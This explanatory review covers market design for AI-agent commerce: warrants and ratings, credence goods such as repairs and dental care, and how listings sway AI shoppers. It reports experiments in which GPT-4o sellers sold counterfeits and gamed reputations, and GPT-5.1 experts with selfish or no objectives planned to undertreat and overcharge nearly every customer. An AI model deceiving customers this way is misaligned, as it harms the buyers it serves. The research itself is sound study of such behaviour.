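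Buyers who worked this out would refuse every claim of high quality. Sellers would then offer only low-quality goods, honestly labelled, and earn $9 a round, as in Akerlof's lemons market. Warrants can prevent this if buyers refuse only the high-quality claims that carry no warrant. An honest seller then loses nothing by staking the $8, while a liar expects to forfeit it, and selling four warranted high-quality units earns the seller $16. Grossman relied on buyers being similarly sceptical of a missing label.

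### How often buyers have to challenge

Let *p* be the chance that a buyer challenges a warranted lie. The lie earns 6 when nobody challenges and −2 when somebody does, so on average it earns

6(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 6 − 8*p*.

Selling high quality honestly earns 4, so lying is less profitable than honesty once *p* is above 1/4. The general threshold for lying is also 1/4, because a successful lie earns 2 more than honesty and a failed one earns 6 less. Lei and colleagues reach 1/4 in their appendix by dividing the extra cost of making a good unit, 2, by the stake, 8.

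The paper's threshold, a one-quarter chance *p* of being challenged, applies to a seller that could make good products but is tempted not to. A trader with a warehouse of cheap stock earns a margin of only 1 by selling it honestly, so lying is more profitable until *p* passes 5/8. A limited budget also raises the threshold. With $18, a seller can offer nine falsely warranted units, earning 9 × (6 − 8*p*), or four honest units, earning $16. Lying earns less only when *p* is above 38/72, or about 53%, assuming the stakes don't come out of the same $18, which the paper leaves open. A seller that is short of cash or unable to make the good product is therefore deterred only if it expects a challenge more than half the time.

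Rates that high are plausible if software files the challenges. A shopper might not bother to file one for a $7 gain, but an agent can compare each delivery with the listing and submit the claim automatically. A marketplace can also raise the stake. A $20 stake lowers the threshold from 25% to 10% for a seller with a good product to offer, but it ties up more of honest sellers' money.

Warrants also deal with sellers who cheat, close the shop and reopen under another name. Fining or suing such a seller requires finding them first, whereas with a warrant the platform already holds the money.

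### What the GPT-4o sellers did

Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. Besides the main comparison, they tried three conditions in which they posted an alarming notice to the sellers at the start, saying that platform fees had gone up, competitors had cut prices, or a loan payment was due in seven days. The table gives averages per run, with the standard deviation across the five runs after the ±. "Counterfeits" are low-quality units sold as high-quality.

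| | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, with warrants | Seller profit, ratings only | Seller profit, with warrants | Buyer gain, ratings only | Buyer gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 45.8 ± 21.5 | 14.0 ± 9.4 | 1,234 | 1,625 | 776 | 1,485 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 ± 5.8 | 0.0 | 1,506 | 1,584 | 1,432 | 1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 ± 6.6 | 8.0 ± 7.8 | 1,449 | 1,530 | 1,351 | 1,450 |
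| Debt | 9.6 ± 8.4 | 1.0 ± 2.2 | 1,543 | 1,575 | 1,447 | 1,565 |

In the main comparison, warrants cut counterfeits by about 70% and left both buyers and sellers better off. Most of the gain came from sellers making more good products, with honest high-quality sales rising from 216 to about 365 per run. The drop in counterfeits is roughly three times its standard error, so it is probably real even with only five runs.

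The reason is less clear. The 14 counterfeits in the warranted market earned their sellers $84, exactly $6 each, and the buyers' total adds up only if they collected nothing from challenges. On these figures, no seller forfeited a stake. The liars may have left their false listings unwarranted, buyers may have failed to challenge, or the totals may exclude the payments. If the liars skipped the warrant, buyers bought from them anyway, since everything on sale was sold, and a profit-seeking seller could have lied on every unit at no risk. Something else must then have held the sellers back, possibly their instructions, which warned that buyers might not take everything on offer and, in the warranted market, also spelled out the penalty for a false claim.

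In both markets, GPT-4o sellers deceived buyers less than would have been profitable. Theory predicts that sellers without warrants will lie about everything, but only 13% of the units sold without warrants were counterfeit. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is several generations old, and a more capable seller might find the profitable strategy it missed. The small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to make a profit did become less honest.

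The three notices cause a bigger problem for the comparison. Sellers with only ratings sold between 7 and 10 counterfeits after any of the notices, fewer than the 14 that sellers with warrants sold without a notice. In another set of ratings-only runs, where the researchers also questioned sellers about their plans, sellers listed about 132 counterfeits per run. The payoffs were the same throughout. Lei and colleagues posted the notices in a channel where sellers could also talk to each other, and the main comparison apparently had no such channel (the paper describes it both ways). Talking or reading the notice may have reduced lying more than warrants did, and the design can't separate the effect of talking from that of the notice.

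Warrants lost most of their effect in the price war, where counterfeits fell only from 9.8 to 8.0. Lei and colleagues suggest that pressure on margins reduces the advantage of honesty. But the platform still set all the prices, so the price-war notice did not change any seller's margin, and any effect came from its wording. Warrants removed nearly all counterfeits in the debt condition, but with only five runs, the difference between the two conditions is about the size of its standard error and may be due to chance.

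### Where ratings fail

Lei and colleagues also used the simulation to study how ratings break down. In every round of a ratings-only market, they asked each seller five questions outside the game and kept these out of its memory. Each question described a known weakness of ratings and offered an exploitative answer and an honest one.

| Weakness | What a dishonest seller does | Share of exploitative answers |
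|---|---|---|
| Last round | Cheats when there are no future customers to lose | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drops a bad record and starts again under a new name | 63% |
| First rounds | Cheats before any ratings exist | 43% |
| Unequal stakes | Builds a good record cheaply in order to use it later | 23% |
| Delay | Cheats while bad ratings are still on their way | 16% |

The percentages are weak evidence of what sellers planned to do because the questions were leading. The question about re-entry included the claim that sellers had earned bad reviews through past fraud, whether or not they had. The question about unequal stakes was whether they would lower their prices, which the market didn't allow.

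Sellers reset their identities about eleven times per run. In the main ratings-only runs, low-quality goods peaked at about 48 units in round 1, and later rounds had between 10 and 13. Sellers' explanations for selling counterfeits mentioned deception mostly in rounds 8 to 10. People behave similarly on real marketplaces. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site. The simulated warranted market had no rise towards the end, which makes sense because sellers can lose a stake as easily in the last round as in the first.

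Real marketplaces have other problems that the simulation omits, since its buyers rated every purchase and nobody wrote fake reviews. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by Swapneel Mehta, Aaron Nichols, Nina Mazar and Van Alstyne, describes several. Sellers on Amazon and eBay buy reviews to get a new product started. Platforms could verify sellers more strictly, but they earn money from having more sellers. Writing a rating also takes time and doesn't help the buyer who has already been cheated.

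### Human buyers and scripted sellers

The same four researchers tested warrants on people in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 250 Americans and randomly assigned half to a market with ratings and half to one with ratings and warrants. In each of seven rounds, each person could buy up to three products from seven sellers, all of whom claimed high quality.

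The working paper describes these sellers as seven bots following fixed scripts, although Lei and colleagues describe them as driven by language models. One is always honest and always posts a warrant. One always cheats. Another, the "politician", sells good products for two rounds, cheats until it makes a sale, then returns to good products. The dishonesty was largely built in, so the experiment can show how people respond to warrants but is little evidence of whether AI sellers choose to lie.

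People did respond to warrants. A warranted product sold about 0.31 more units per round than one without a warrant, even though it cost 12 instead of 10, and it made its first sale more than three rounds earlier. The working paper compares the 0.31 with 0.16 for a one-step increase in a seller's net rating and concludes that warrants are nearly twice as valuable as ratings. That ratio depends on the rating scale, because it compares having a warrant with a single step in rating.

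Products without a warrant sold about 0.19 fewer units per round in the warranted market than similar products did in the market with ratings only. This looks like the scepticism that was so weak among the Harvard students, although some of the drop must have come from buyers spending their limited money on warranted goods. It may be easier to notice that a listing lacks a badge others have than that someone chose not to report a number.

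Buyers nonetheless ended up worse off with warrants. Total sales fell by 11.4% because warranted goods cost 20% more and the researchers gave people the same amount to spend. Some people also challenged true claims, apparently hoping for a payout, and lost the fee each time. The working paper reports that false claims became less common, but according to a note in the draft, that result still needs a statistical test.

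The stake was also rather small. A seller who sold a bad product under a warrant and lost the challenge still made a profit of 2. An honest seller with a warrant made 6, so honesty was more profitable as long as buyers challenged more than half of the lies. But a seller who lied without a warrant and found a buyer made 8, more than anyone else. As in TruthMarketTwin, the mechanism works only if buyers reject claims without a warrant.

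### When a more thorough check loses good sellers

Ratings and warrants both depend on what earlier buyers found out and passed on. AI agents will produce much more of this information, since they can question sellers in detail and report the answers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, models what buyers collectively learn from such checks but does not include lying.

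The example is hiring a caterer. A customer can check some things in advance, such as the menu, the date and whether the kitchen can handle a guest's allergy. Others, such as the taste of the food, become known only at the event. Customers arrive one after another. Each can pay to check a caterer, hires it if it passes, and leaves a record for later customers. The platform may record the result of every check, or only whether the caterer passed overall.

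A customer bothers to check a caterer only if

(value of a good event × chance that a caterer who passes does a good job) − price − (cost of checking ÷ chance of passing)

is more than zero. When a run of bad luck pushes the estimate below zero for every customer, nobody checks that caterer again, so nobody ever finds out that the estimate was wrong. Lucier and colleagues call such a firm "lost".

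The proof uses a single firm, which here can be the caterer. A good event is worth 1, checking costs 0.2 and the price is zero. The caterer either suits almost everybody and passes 99% of basic checks, or suits almost nobody and passes 1%. Customers start out thinking the two are equally likely, but the caterer is in fact the kind that suits almost everybody. A caterer who passes does a good job half the time.

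At the start, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.1, so the first customer checks. If the caterer fails that check, the estimated chance of passing falls to about 2% and nobody comes back. But a good caterer rarely fails, and the chance that it ever loses its customers is only 1 in 99.

Now agents add a question, say about an unusual diet, that even a good caterer passes only two times in three. Customers get a more reliable result, because a caterer who passes both checks does a good job 75% of the time. But the good caterer now passes both only 66% of the time. If the platform records just "failed", the next customer can't tell a caterer who couldn't handle one guest's diet from one who suits nobody. A single failure at the start lowers the estimated chance of passing from 33% to about 17%, below the 27% needed to make checking worthwhile, so customers stop checking the good caterer at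 least 34% of the time.

A customer who knows the caterer is good gains 0.295 on average with either kind of check, so the difference between the checks depends on whether customers still know this. In the long run, customers get about 0.292 with the simple check and at most 0.195 with the thorough one. If the platform had recorded each answer separately, the failed diet question would not have counted against the caterer's general suitability, and the caterer's chance of being lost would have stayed at 1 in 99.

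This example is harsher than real life because the price is zero. Customers lose no money on a disappointing event, so the better check saves them none. With a real price, customers would avoid some bad purchases, and that benefit could outweigh the loss of caterers.

In simulated markets, more thorough checks usually left customers better off. Lucier and colleagues ran markets of 15 firms and 5,000 customers, with up to five checks per firm. With all five checks, when the platform recorded each result, about 13 firms survived on average and customers' average gain was 0.92. When it recorded only pass or fail, about 7 firms survived and the average gain was 0.76. Customers in the basic setup still did better as the checks became more thorough, even with pass-or-fail records, but in some variations they did worse. Most of the firms that dropped out deserved to stay but had failed a few checks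 early on.

Making checks cheaper is safer than making them more thorough. Lucier and colleagues prove that if only the cost of checks falls, then in the long run no fewer firms are known to the market and customers are no worse off. More thorough checks carry a second danger when firms can set their own prices. Fewer firms pass each customer's checks, so those that pass face less competition and can charge more, even when the platform records every answer.

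The remedy for pooled records is simple in principle. For each firm and each check, the platform only needs to count how many customers' agents saw a pass and how many saw a failure, and it can keep the conversations private. This assumes the reports are truthful, but sellers who buy reviews would have reason to fake these counts too.

The model bears on honesty indirectly. Sellers invest in quality, or admit flaws, because future customers will reward them for it, and that reward shrinks if buyers reject a third of good sellers after one unlucky check. An ordinary thumbs-down has the same defect as the pass-or-fail record, since it doesn't distinguish a lie about the product from a late delivery.

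### Paying sellers for their evidence

So far the evidence has come from buyers after the sale. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) suggests that buyer agents should pay sellers, registries and testers to produce it beforehand. In the proposed market, an agent would buy verified facts about a product one at a time, often for less than a penny. Early versions of the payment technology already exist. The x402 protocol lets a website charge a program a tiny amount before releasing a page or a record, and Google's AP2 documents that the agent's owner authorised the spending.

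In the main example, an agent looks for a used hatchback under £9,000. The listing shows the model, mileage, photographs and price for free. The agent pays the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history, then £1.50 for invoices, diagnostic codes and tyre and brake measurements. It pays small fees to registries and insurers to learn whether the car has been written off or stolen, or has finance outstanding. If the car still looks good, it puts perhaps £20 towards an independent inspection. It can walk away at any step. For a £15 to £35 engine belt, the agent would spend only a few pence, mostly on the supplier's record of reviews and returns and on a certificate of the belt's materials and origin. Confirming that the part fits would cost a fraction of a penny.

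The payments could help cover the cost of disclosure. In the five-quality example, an inspection fee of 0.6 could keep the seller of quality 2 silent, and a contribution of 0.2 from the buyer would be enough to make it disclose. Ventirozos and Shardlow point out that the payments also help sellers decide where to spend time, because an agent that has already spent £3 to £5 on questions about a car is probably a serious buyer.

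When sellers can charge for information, it is harder to tell why they haven't disclosed it. A seller who asks £0.25 for a car's service history is plainly willing to show it, while one who asks £500 is effectively hiding it. A buyer's agent would need to know the usual price of such a record before treating a high price as a bad sign. Some sellers might also find that an attractive listing earns steady fees from curious agents, and never sell the car. Paid information can also be false. A registry's record of a write-off is hard for the seller to alter, but the seller's own list of materials is only a claim.

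Ventirozos and Shardlow would also let outside reviewers sell opinions, and reviewers would lose reputation and income if later events contradicted them. They present all of this as a vision, with illustrative prices, and describe their claims about competition as hypotheses. They set aside collusion, fake reviewers and sellers who omit unfavorable information.

### Someone has to know the truth afterwards

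Warrants and staked reviews both need somebody to decide, after the fact, whether a claim was true. In TruthMarketTwin, the simulation records the true quality of every unit, so every justified challenge succeeds and every unjustified one fails. The experiment with human buyers used an "oracle" that was always right instead of the jury of users originally planned. The Chinese delivery service Meituan and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Idle Fish do ask juries of users to settle disputes, but such juries will make mistakes.

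The payoffs in TruthMarketTwin show how much mistakes matter. Suppose the judge upholds a challenge against a false claim with probability *a*, and wrongly upholds one against a true claim with probability *e*. A buyer who challenges an honest seller pays 1 and expects to win 8*e*. Once *e* is above 1/8, challenging everything is profitable, and buyer agents could do it automatically. (Some of the human buyers did it even though the oracle gave them no chance of winning.) When buyers challenge every warranted sale, a liar earns 6 − 8*a* and an honest seller of high quality earns 4 − 8*e*, so honesty pays only if

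*a* − *e* > 1/4.

The judge must be at least 25 percentage points more likely to punish a lie than to punish the truth, but a larger stake reduces the required gap. If *a* is the probability of punishing a lie, *e* the probability of punishing the truth, and *S* the stake in dollars, the condition is (*a* − *e*) × *S* > 2. A gap of only five points therefore requires a stake above $40 on an $8 product, and an honest seller would lose a good part of those stakes to mistaken verdicts.

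A laboratory can settle a claim about a phone battery or a leather bag, so the gap between *a* and *e* is wide. A claim that a car needed a new gearbox can be hard to check, because the old gearbox may have been scrapped by the time anyone asks. If the judge can only guess, *a* equals *e*, and no stake is large enough.

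## AI buyers of repairs, treatment and other expert services

Car repairs, medical treatment and other expert services consist largely of credence attributes, so economists call them credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the standard theory, which distinguishes three ways to cheat. An expert undertreats by doing a cheap job when the problem needs an expensive one, overtreats by doing an expensive job when a cheap one would be enough, and overcharges by doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one. Customers notice only undertreatment, because it leaves their problem unsolved.

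The theory has two remedies. Under verifiability, the customer can see and prove what work the expert did, which rules out overcharging. Drivers get some of this by asking the mechanic for the replaced part. Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment.

Each remedy still allows some cheating. A garage whose customers can't see the work has no reason to replace a sound engine, since it can bill for a replacement without doing one. If customers can see the work, the garage can inflate the bill only by actually replacing the engine. This overtreatment wastes parts and labour, whereas overcharging only moves money from the customer to the garage.

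### Why prices of 3 and 7 remove the motive to lie

The experiments below all use the same numbers. A customer has a small problem or a big one, with equal odds, and doesn't know which. The expert learns which it is for free. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A customer who doesn't go to an expert gets 1.6.

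Suppose customers can see which treatment they get. Each expert posts two prices and must charge the price of the treatment provided. Customers can then subtract each treatment's cost from its price to predict what a selfish expert will do.

| Prices (small, big) | Expert's margins | What a selfish expert does | Customer's average gain | Expert's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 1, −1 | Always the small treatment | 2 | 1 |
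| 3, 7 | 1, 1 | Has no reason to lie | 5 | 1 |
| 3, 8 | 1, 2 | Always the big treatment | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 8 | 4, 2 | Always the small treatment | −1 | 4 |

At prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 on either treatment. Customers gain more this way than at any other prices that leave a selfish expert a profit of at least 1, so competition should push experts towards these prices.

This result rests on strong assumptions. Equal margins remove the motive to lie but give no motive to diagnose carefully, and the theory assumes that an expert who earns the same either way will be honest. Customers must also know the expert's costs. An AI agent could help by looking up the wholesale prices of parts and the standard time for a repair. Many garages already charge a single hourly rate for the standard time of each repair, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer read as a possible sign of equal margins.

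Under liability, the customer has less to work out. An expert who must solve the problem will still bill every job at the price for a big problem, so a customer who expects this looks only at that price. Competition lowers it to 5. The expert then earns 3 on a small problem and loses 1 on a big one, an average of 1, and the customer again gains 5.

Without either remedy, a selfish expert always provides the small treatment and charges for the big one. Half the problems stay unsolved, so the customer's average gain is 5 minus the price, and the customer is better off buying only if the price is 3 or less.

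### Students in the role of expert

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these predictions on 936 students, who played 16 rounds in groups of four experts and four customers. In the simplest version, the computer matched each customer with one expert per round. Theory predicts that verifiability and liability will work equally well in this version, but only liability worked.

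| | Neither remedy | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% |
| Big problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | Impossible |

Verifiability failed because only about 4% of the experts' offers had equal margins. The most common offer was 6 and 8. Those prices would split the gains evenly if the expert were honest, and they probably looked fair to both sides, but they made undertreatment the more profitable choice. Even with neither remedy, 27% of experts treated every customer correctly in all 16 rounds.

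Dulleck and colleagues also ran markets in which customers could choose among the four experts. Prices fell by about two units and more customers bought, but experts who weren't liable still undertreated at high rates.

### GPT-5.1 on both sides of the market

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the competitive version with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all four experts and all four customers. The instructions used the neutral names "Player A" and "Player B". Every expert posted two prices, saw all four customers' problems, and decided how it would treat and bill each customer, including those who then went elsewhere. Erlei and Meub could therefore measure how much the experts intended to cheat even when nobody bought.

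The experts either had no set objective or had to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or maximise the two sides' total payoff. Combining these four options with three sets of rules (verifiability, liability or neither) made 12 conditions. Erlei and Meub simulated 50 one-shot markets in each, 600 in total.

With neither remedy, customers stayed away from every kind of expert except those told to maximise the total payoff, whose prices averaged 2 and 6. Experts given no objective behaved like those told to be selfish, always planning to do the small treatment and charge the price of the big one. Instructions to be fair or to maximise the total payoff eliminated most cheating. Under liability, every customer bought, but selfish experts and those with no objective charged 8 for everything, leaving customers a gain of 2 instead of the 5 that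 theory predicts.

The AI customers' choices are clearest in the verifiability markets. The last column is a rough calculation from the average prices and the experts' intentions.

| Expert's objective | Average prices (small, big) | Experts' intentions | Customers who came | Gain on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 7 | Widespread cheating | All | About 1 |
| Own payoff | 5, 9 | Widespread cheating | None | About 0 |
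| Fairness | 6, 8 | Mostly honest | None | Between 2 and 3 |
| Total payoff | 2, 3 | Honest | Nearly all | About 7.5 |

Customers went to cheats who charged 4 and 7 and refused experts who charged 6 and 8 and were mostly honest. They seem to have reacted to price levels rather than margins. A customer who calculated margins would have seen that 4 and 7 reward undertreatment and refused those prices. That customer would also have refused 6 and 8, because a customer can't tell from margins alone that an expert has instructions to be fair.

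The selfish GPT-5.1 experts at 5 and 9 are also a problem for the theory, which assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from lying will be honest. Their margins were equal, yet they still planned to cheat, so their customers were right to stay away.

### Sixteen rounds of the same market

Erlei and Meub then let the agents play for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition, and left out liability because it had already worked. In half of the conditions, customers could recognise an expert they had used before, but they knew only their own history with that expert. Prices fell quickly, and by round 4 almost all customers of selfish experts were buying, but the experts did not become more honest. The table compares the share of big problems they undertreated with the figures for the students in the competitive markets.

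| Expert | Neither remedy | Reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

GPT-5.1 cheated nearly always or almost never, depending on its instructions. Students were in between, and both reputation and verifiability made them more honest. Experts with the fairness objective did overtreat at least a quarter of small problems, perhaps because the big treatment evened out the two sides' payoffs.

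The AI customers also tended to choose the same expert. An expert who had any customers served about three of the four on average, compared with about one and a half in the student markets. A dishonest expert with the lowest price could therefore harm most of the customers in a market at once.

Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability was at best neutral and that reputation had mixed effects. In their strongest example of harm, customers of selfish experts earned $160 per market over the 16 rounds without reputation and $55 with it, which is less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

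Chance explains most of that difference. If every expert does the small treatment, only customers with small problems benefit, so earnings depend on how many customers happen to have small problems. By back-calculation from the reported prices and earnings, about 69% of the treated customers had small problems in the markets without reputation, compared with about 47% in the markets with it. Reputation can't have caused this gap, because customers can't know which problem they have. The next table recalculates the gains for selfish experts using the intended even odds of a small problem, counting 1.6 for each customer who stayed at home.

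| Rules | Average price paid | Reported gain per customer per round | Share with small problems | Gain at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 3.9 | 2.5 | 69% | 1.2 |
| Reputation | 4.1 | 0.9 | 47% | 1.1 |
| Verifiability | 2.7 | 1.9 | 45% | 2.4 |
| Verifiability and reputation | 2.9 | 2.3 | 52% | 2.1 |

On these figures, reputation made little difference. Verifiability helped customers because it stopped experts from charging the high price for the small treatment, and buying became better than not buying. But experts still left the big problems unsolved, so verifiability reduced what cheating cost customers but not the amount of cheating.

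Comparing the efficiency of the AI agents and the students also needs care, because the student experts, unlike the AI experts, received 1.6 for doing nothing, and the calculation subtracts this. Erlei and Meub report that, without either remedy, GPT-5.1 with no objective achieved 47% of the possible gains and the students only 13%. Total income per round was almost the same, at 14.6 for GPT-5.1 and 14.3 for the students.

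### Asking the expert's agent to be fair

The instruction an expert's owner writes affected honesty far more than any rule except liability, but whether an honest instruction is profitable depends on the rules. With neither remedy, experts with the fairness objective roughly broke even, while those with no objective earned about 2 per round, so a profit-seeking owner would not choose fairness. Under verifiability, fair experts earned 0.85 and those with no objective earned 0.69. With reputation as well, they earned 1.15 and 0.87. In both of these cases, an owner who cared only about money would choose fairness.

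But all four experts in each market had the same objective, so these figures don't show whether a fair expert would keep its customers if selfish rivals charged less. It might lose them, since customers tended to choose low prices.

Customers might choose differently if they could see the instruction. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human customers trusted AI experts less than human ones when they couldn't see the AI's objective. When the objective was visible, human experts who cared about their customers could out-compete selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI with that concern written into its objective. A customer's agent can read a written instruction more easily than it can verify a person's good intentions. The customer would still need assurance that the expert's agent was running on the displayed instruction, unchanged.

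### Taxis, computers and teeth

Experts outside the laboratory also respond to what they think the customer knows. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours, but manipulated the bills of passengers who seemed not to know the local tariff.

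Experts also respond to who is paying. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, took computers to repair shops and told some of the shops that insurance would cover the bill. The average bill was about €70 for customers who didn't mention insurance and more than 80% higher for those who did. According to TechSpot, four of the 61 shops visited billed for parts they hadn't installed, and five, all of which knew about the insurance, charged for needless repairs. In a follow-up survey of 15 shops, most chose the explanation that insured customers worry less about costs. An agent that arranges a repair should therefore not disclose its owner's insurance or budget until it has a quote.

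The most detailed evidence comes from dentists. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one healthy-looking test patient to 180 dentists in the Zurich area. He had a shallow spot of decay, confined to the enamel, which did not need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Every dentist examined him and saw the same X-ray, yet 50 of the 180, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. They recommended between one and six fillings, involving 13 different teeth in total, at an average cost of 535 francs.

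Some of these dentists may have made honest mistakes, but the pattern suggests that money mattered too. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, and the risk of such a recommendation fell by about one percentage point with each extra day of waiting. Dentists with free appointments seem to have recommended unnecessary treatment to use the time. An agent that books the earliest available appointment, as most people would want, could send its owner to the dentists most likely to recommend unnecessary fillings.

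Swiss dentists must also display their price level in the practice, but only 39% did. Those who did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. The notice itself probably didn't make them more honest. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others. An agent could still treat a missing notice as a bad sign, as sceptical buyers treat a seller's silence.

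### What a second opinion changes

An agent with medical or mechanical knowledge could give a second opinion on every recommendation. A Swiss study cited by Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health and habits, but the gap is some evidence of how much expert knowledge could help an ordinary patient.

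Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether the prospect of a second opinion deters needless treatment. In half of the visits, the patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to an online dental platform and was curious to compare the two recommendations. Of the dentists who heard this, 26.7% recommended a filling, compared with 28.9% of the others. With 90 visits in each group, the experiment can't rule out an effect of about ten percentage points in either direction, but it found no sign of a strong deterrent.

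Informed patients did better in an experiment in Chinese hospitals by Currie and co-authors, which Gottschalk and colleagues describe. Doctors there earned kickbacks on the drugs they prescribed. Students posing as patients with flu-like symptoms got antibiotics 64% of the time, but only 39% of the time if they signalled that they knew about antibiotic misuse. The difference from the dental case may lie in the kind of knowledge. Antibiotics don't cure flu in any patient, so the doctor could see that the patient already knew the answer. Whether a particular tooth needs a filling depends on that tooth, and the dentist could expect the platform to give a vague reply or could disagree with it.

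The penalty for a bad recommendation also matters. A patient whose agent objects to a filling will probably decline it, and a dentist who loses only that sale has risked nothing by suggesting it. In the earlier formula for when lying is profitable, *L* is then close to zero, so even a very high chance of detection would not deter the dentist. Second opinions can therefore protect the patients who get them while other patients receive the same bad advice as before. Deterrence requires a larger loss, which an agent could impose by, for example, never returning to that dentist or reporting the disagreement to other patients' agents.

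Direct evidence on AI in this role is recent. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in outpatient care, concludes that generative AI can inform patients on a large scale and change their relationship with doctors. According to the paper, earlier field experiments, including the Athens taxi rides, show that better-informed customers can discipline experts. The results from the Zurich dentists suggest that this effect will vary with how specific the AI's answer is to the patient.

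Agents could also draw on other customers' experience. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter returned to computer repairs in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* to study whether online information helps. Shops with good ratings in the reviews that Yelp recommended tended to charge less. Shops with positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend charged more, so those reviews were misleading. An agent that averaged all the reviews would have mixed the informative ones with the misleading ones.

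Cheap diagnosis also weakens the flat price that liability produces. At a flat price of 5, customers with small problems subsidise those with big ones. If agents can tell their owners in advance which problem they have, a garage that does only small jobs can offer those with small problems a price of 3. Other garages are then left with the big problems, lose 1 on each, and must raise their price to 7. Dulleck and Kerschbamer worried mainly that customers would pay for several diagnoses, which would matter less if an agent's diagnosis were almost free. But the flat price also insured car owners against big problems, and those who have big problems would lose that insurance.

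### Photos, logs and price lists

An agent with expert knowledge can turn credence attributes into ones a buyer can check if it can get evidence that the expert didn't produce. A passenger's phone records the taxi's route, and the tariff is public. A chamber of commerce publishes standard times for many repairs, so an agent can compare them with the hours on a bill. The patient in Zurich brought his own X-ray, so a competent agent could have read it before he saw any dentist.

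Agents also have to check whether the work was needed. If they only compare the invoice with the work done, a garage can't bill for work it didn't do, but it can still earn more by doing unnecessary work. In the student markets with competition, experts overtreated 8% of small problems when neither remedy was in place, 13% when customers could verify the work, and 19% when experts could also build a reputation. A photo of a new part shows that the garage fitted it, but an agent needs evidence about the old part to judge whether the car needed it.

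Something similar happened in *Promoting Less Complex and More Honest Price Negotiations*, where 50 participants negotiated over used cars with authenticated records. Only 5 of their 49 statements about the data were false, a large drop from the ordinary negotiations. Sellers turned to claims harder to refute, making 20 false statements about the price. In 7 of the 11 cases where somebody mentioned an alternative deal, the deal didn't exist.

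The case for forced disclosure is much weaker where the expert produces the evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that restorers of historic cars photograph each step of their work, which suits customers who are never in the workshop. But a dishonest mechanic could photograph a worn brake pad from another car, or only the parts that look bad. An agent can also ask for a picture with the number plate in the frame, a scan from a reader that the owner plugs in, or the old part itself. Each request makes lying harder, but a mechanic who damages a part before photographing it would still pass these checks.

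Paying one expert to diagnose and another to treat removes the first expert's motive to exaggerate the problem. Many countries do this by separating doctors from pharmacies, and an AI agent could do it for cars by sending the owner to an inspector who does no repairs. It works best before the job starts, because the work can destroy the evidence, as when a dentist drills out decay to place a filling. Once a mechanic has opened the gearbox, taking the car elsewhere means reassembling it first. A remote second opinion would be most valuable at that point, but it would have to rely on the mechanic's own pictures.

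## Listings, fake shops and confusing prices aimed at AI shoppers

Gaming means changing what a buyer's agent sees without improving the product. A mechanic could do this by giving the customer's agent a photo of a worn brake pad from another car. Sellers of ordinary goods can also plant false evidence where agents will look for it, reword or rearrange a listing so that agents pick it more often, or write a price so complicated that agents get the sum wrong.

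Few sellers have much reason to game AI shoppers yet. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is around 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. Most of the evidence on gaming therefore comes from tests and simulations. The exception is fake shops, which existed long before AI agents and now deceive them too.

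### Position, badges and wording

The cleanest way to find out what sways an agent is to send it to a mock shop. Researchers did this in 2025 with agents from several developers, varying the listings at random. In a real shop, a sponsored product may also be cheaper or better known, but if the "sponsored" tag is assigned at random, any difference in how often agents pick the tagged product must come from the tag.

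The agents had strong position biases, so the same product sold better or worse depending on its place in the list. These biases differed between developers and between versions of one developer's model, and they persisted when agents received only text without the page layout. No single slot is therefore best for every agent, and a seller who pays for the first slot may not be getting the best one. Agents were also consistently less likely to choose products with a sponsored tag and more likely to choose products that the platform endorsed. The weight they gave to price, ratings and reviews varied sharply from model to model, and a model update could change market shares even when the products stayed the same. Newer versions were better at simple tasks in which one product was clearly the best, but position still affected their choices.

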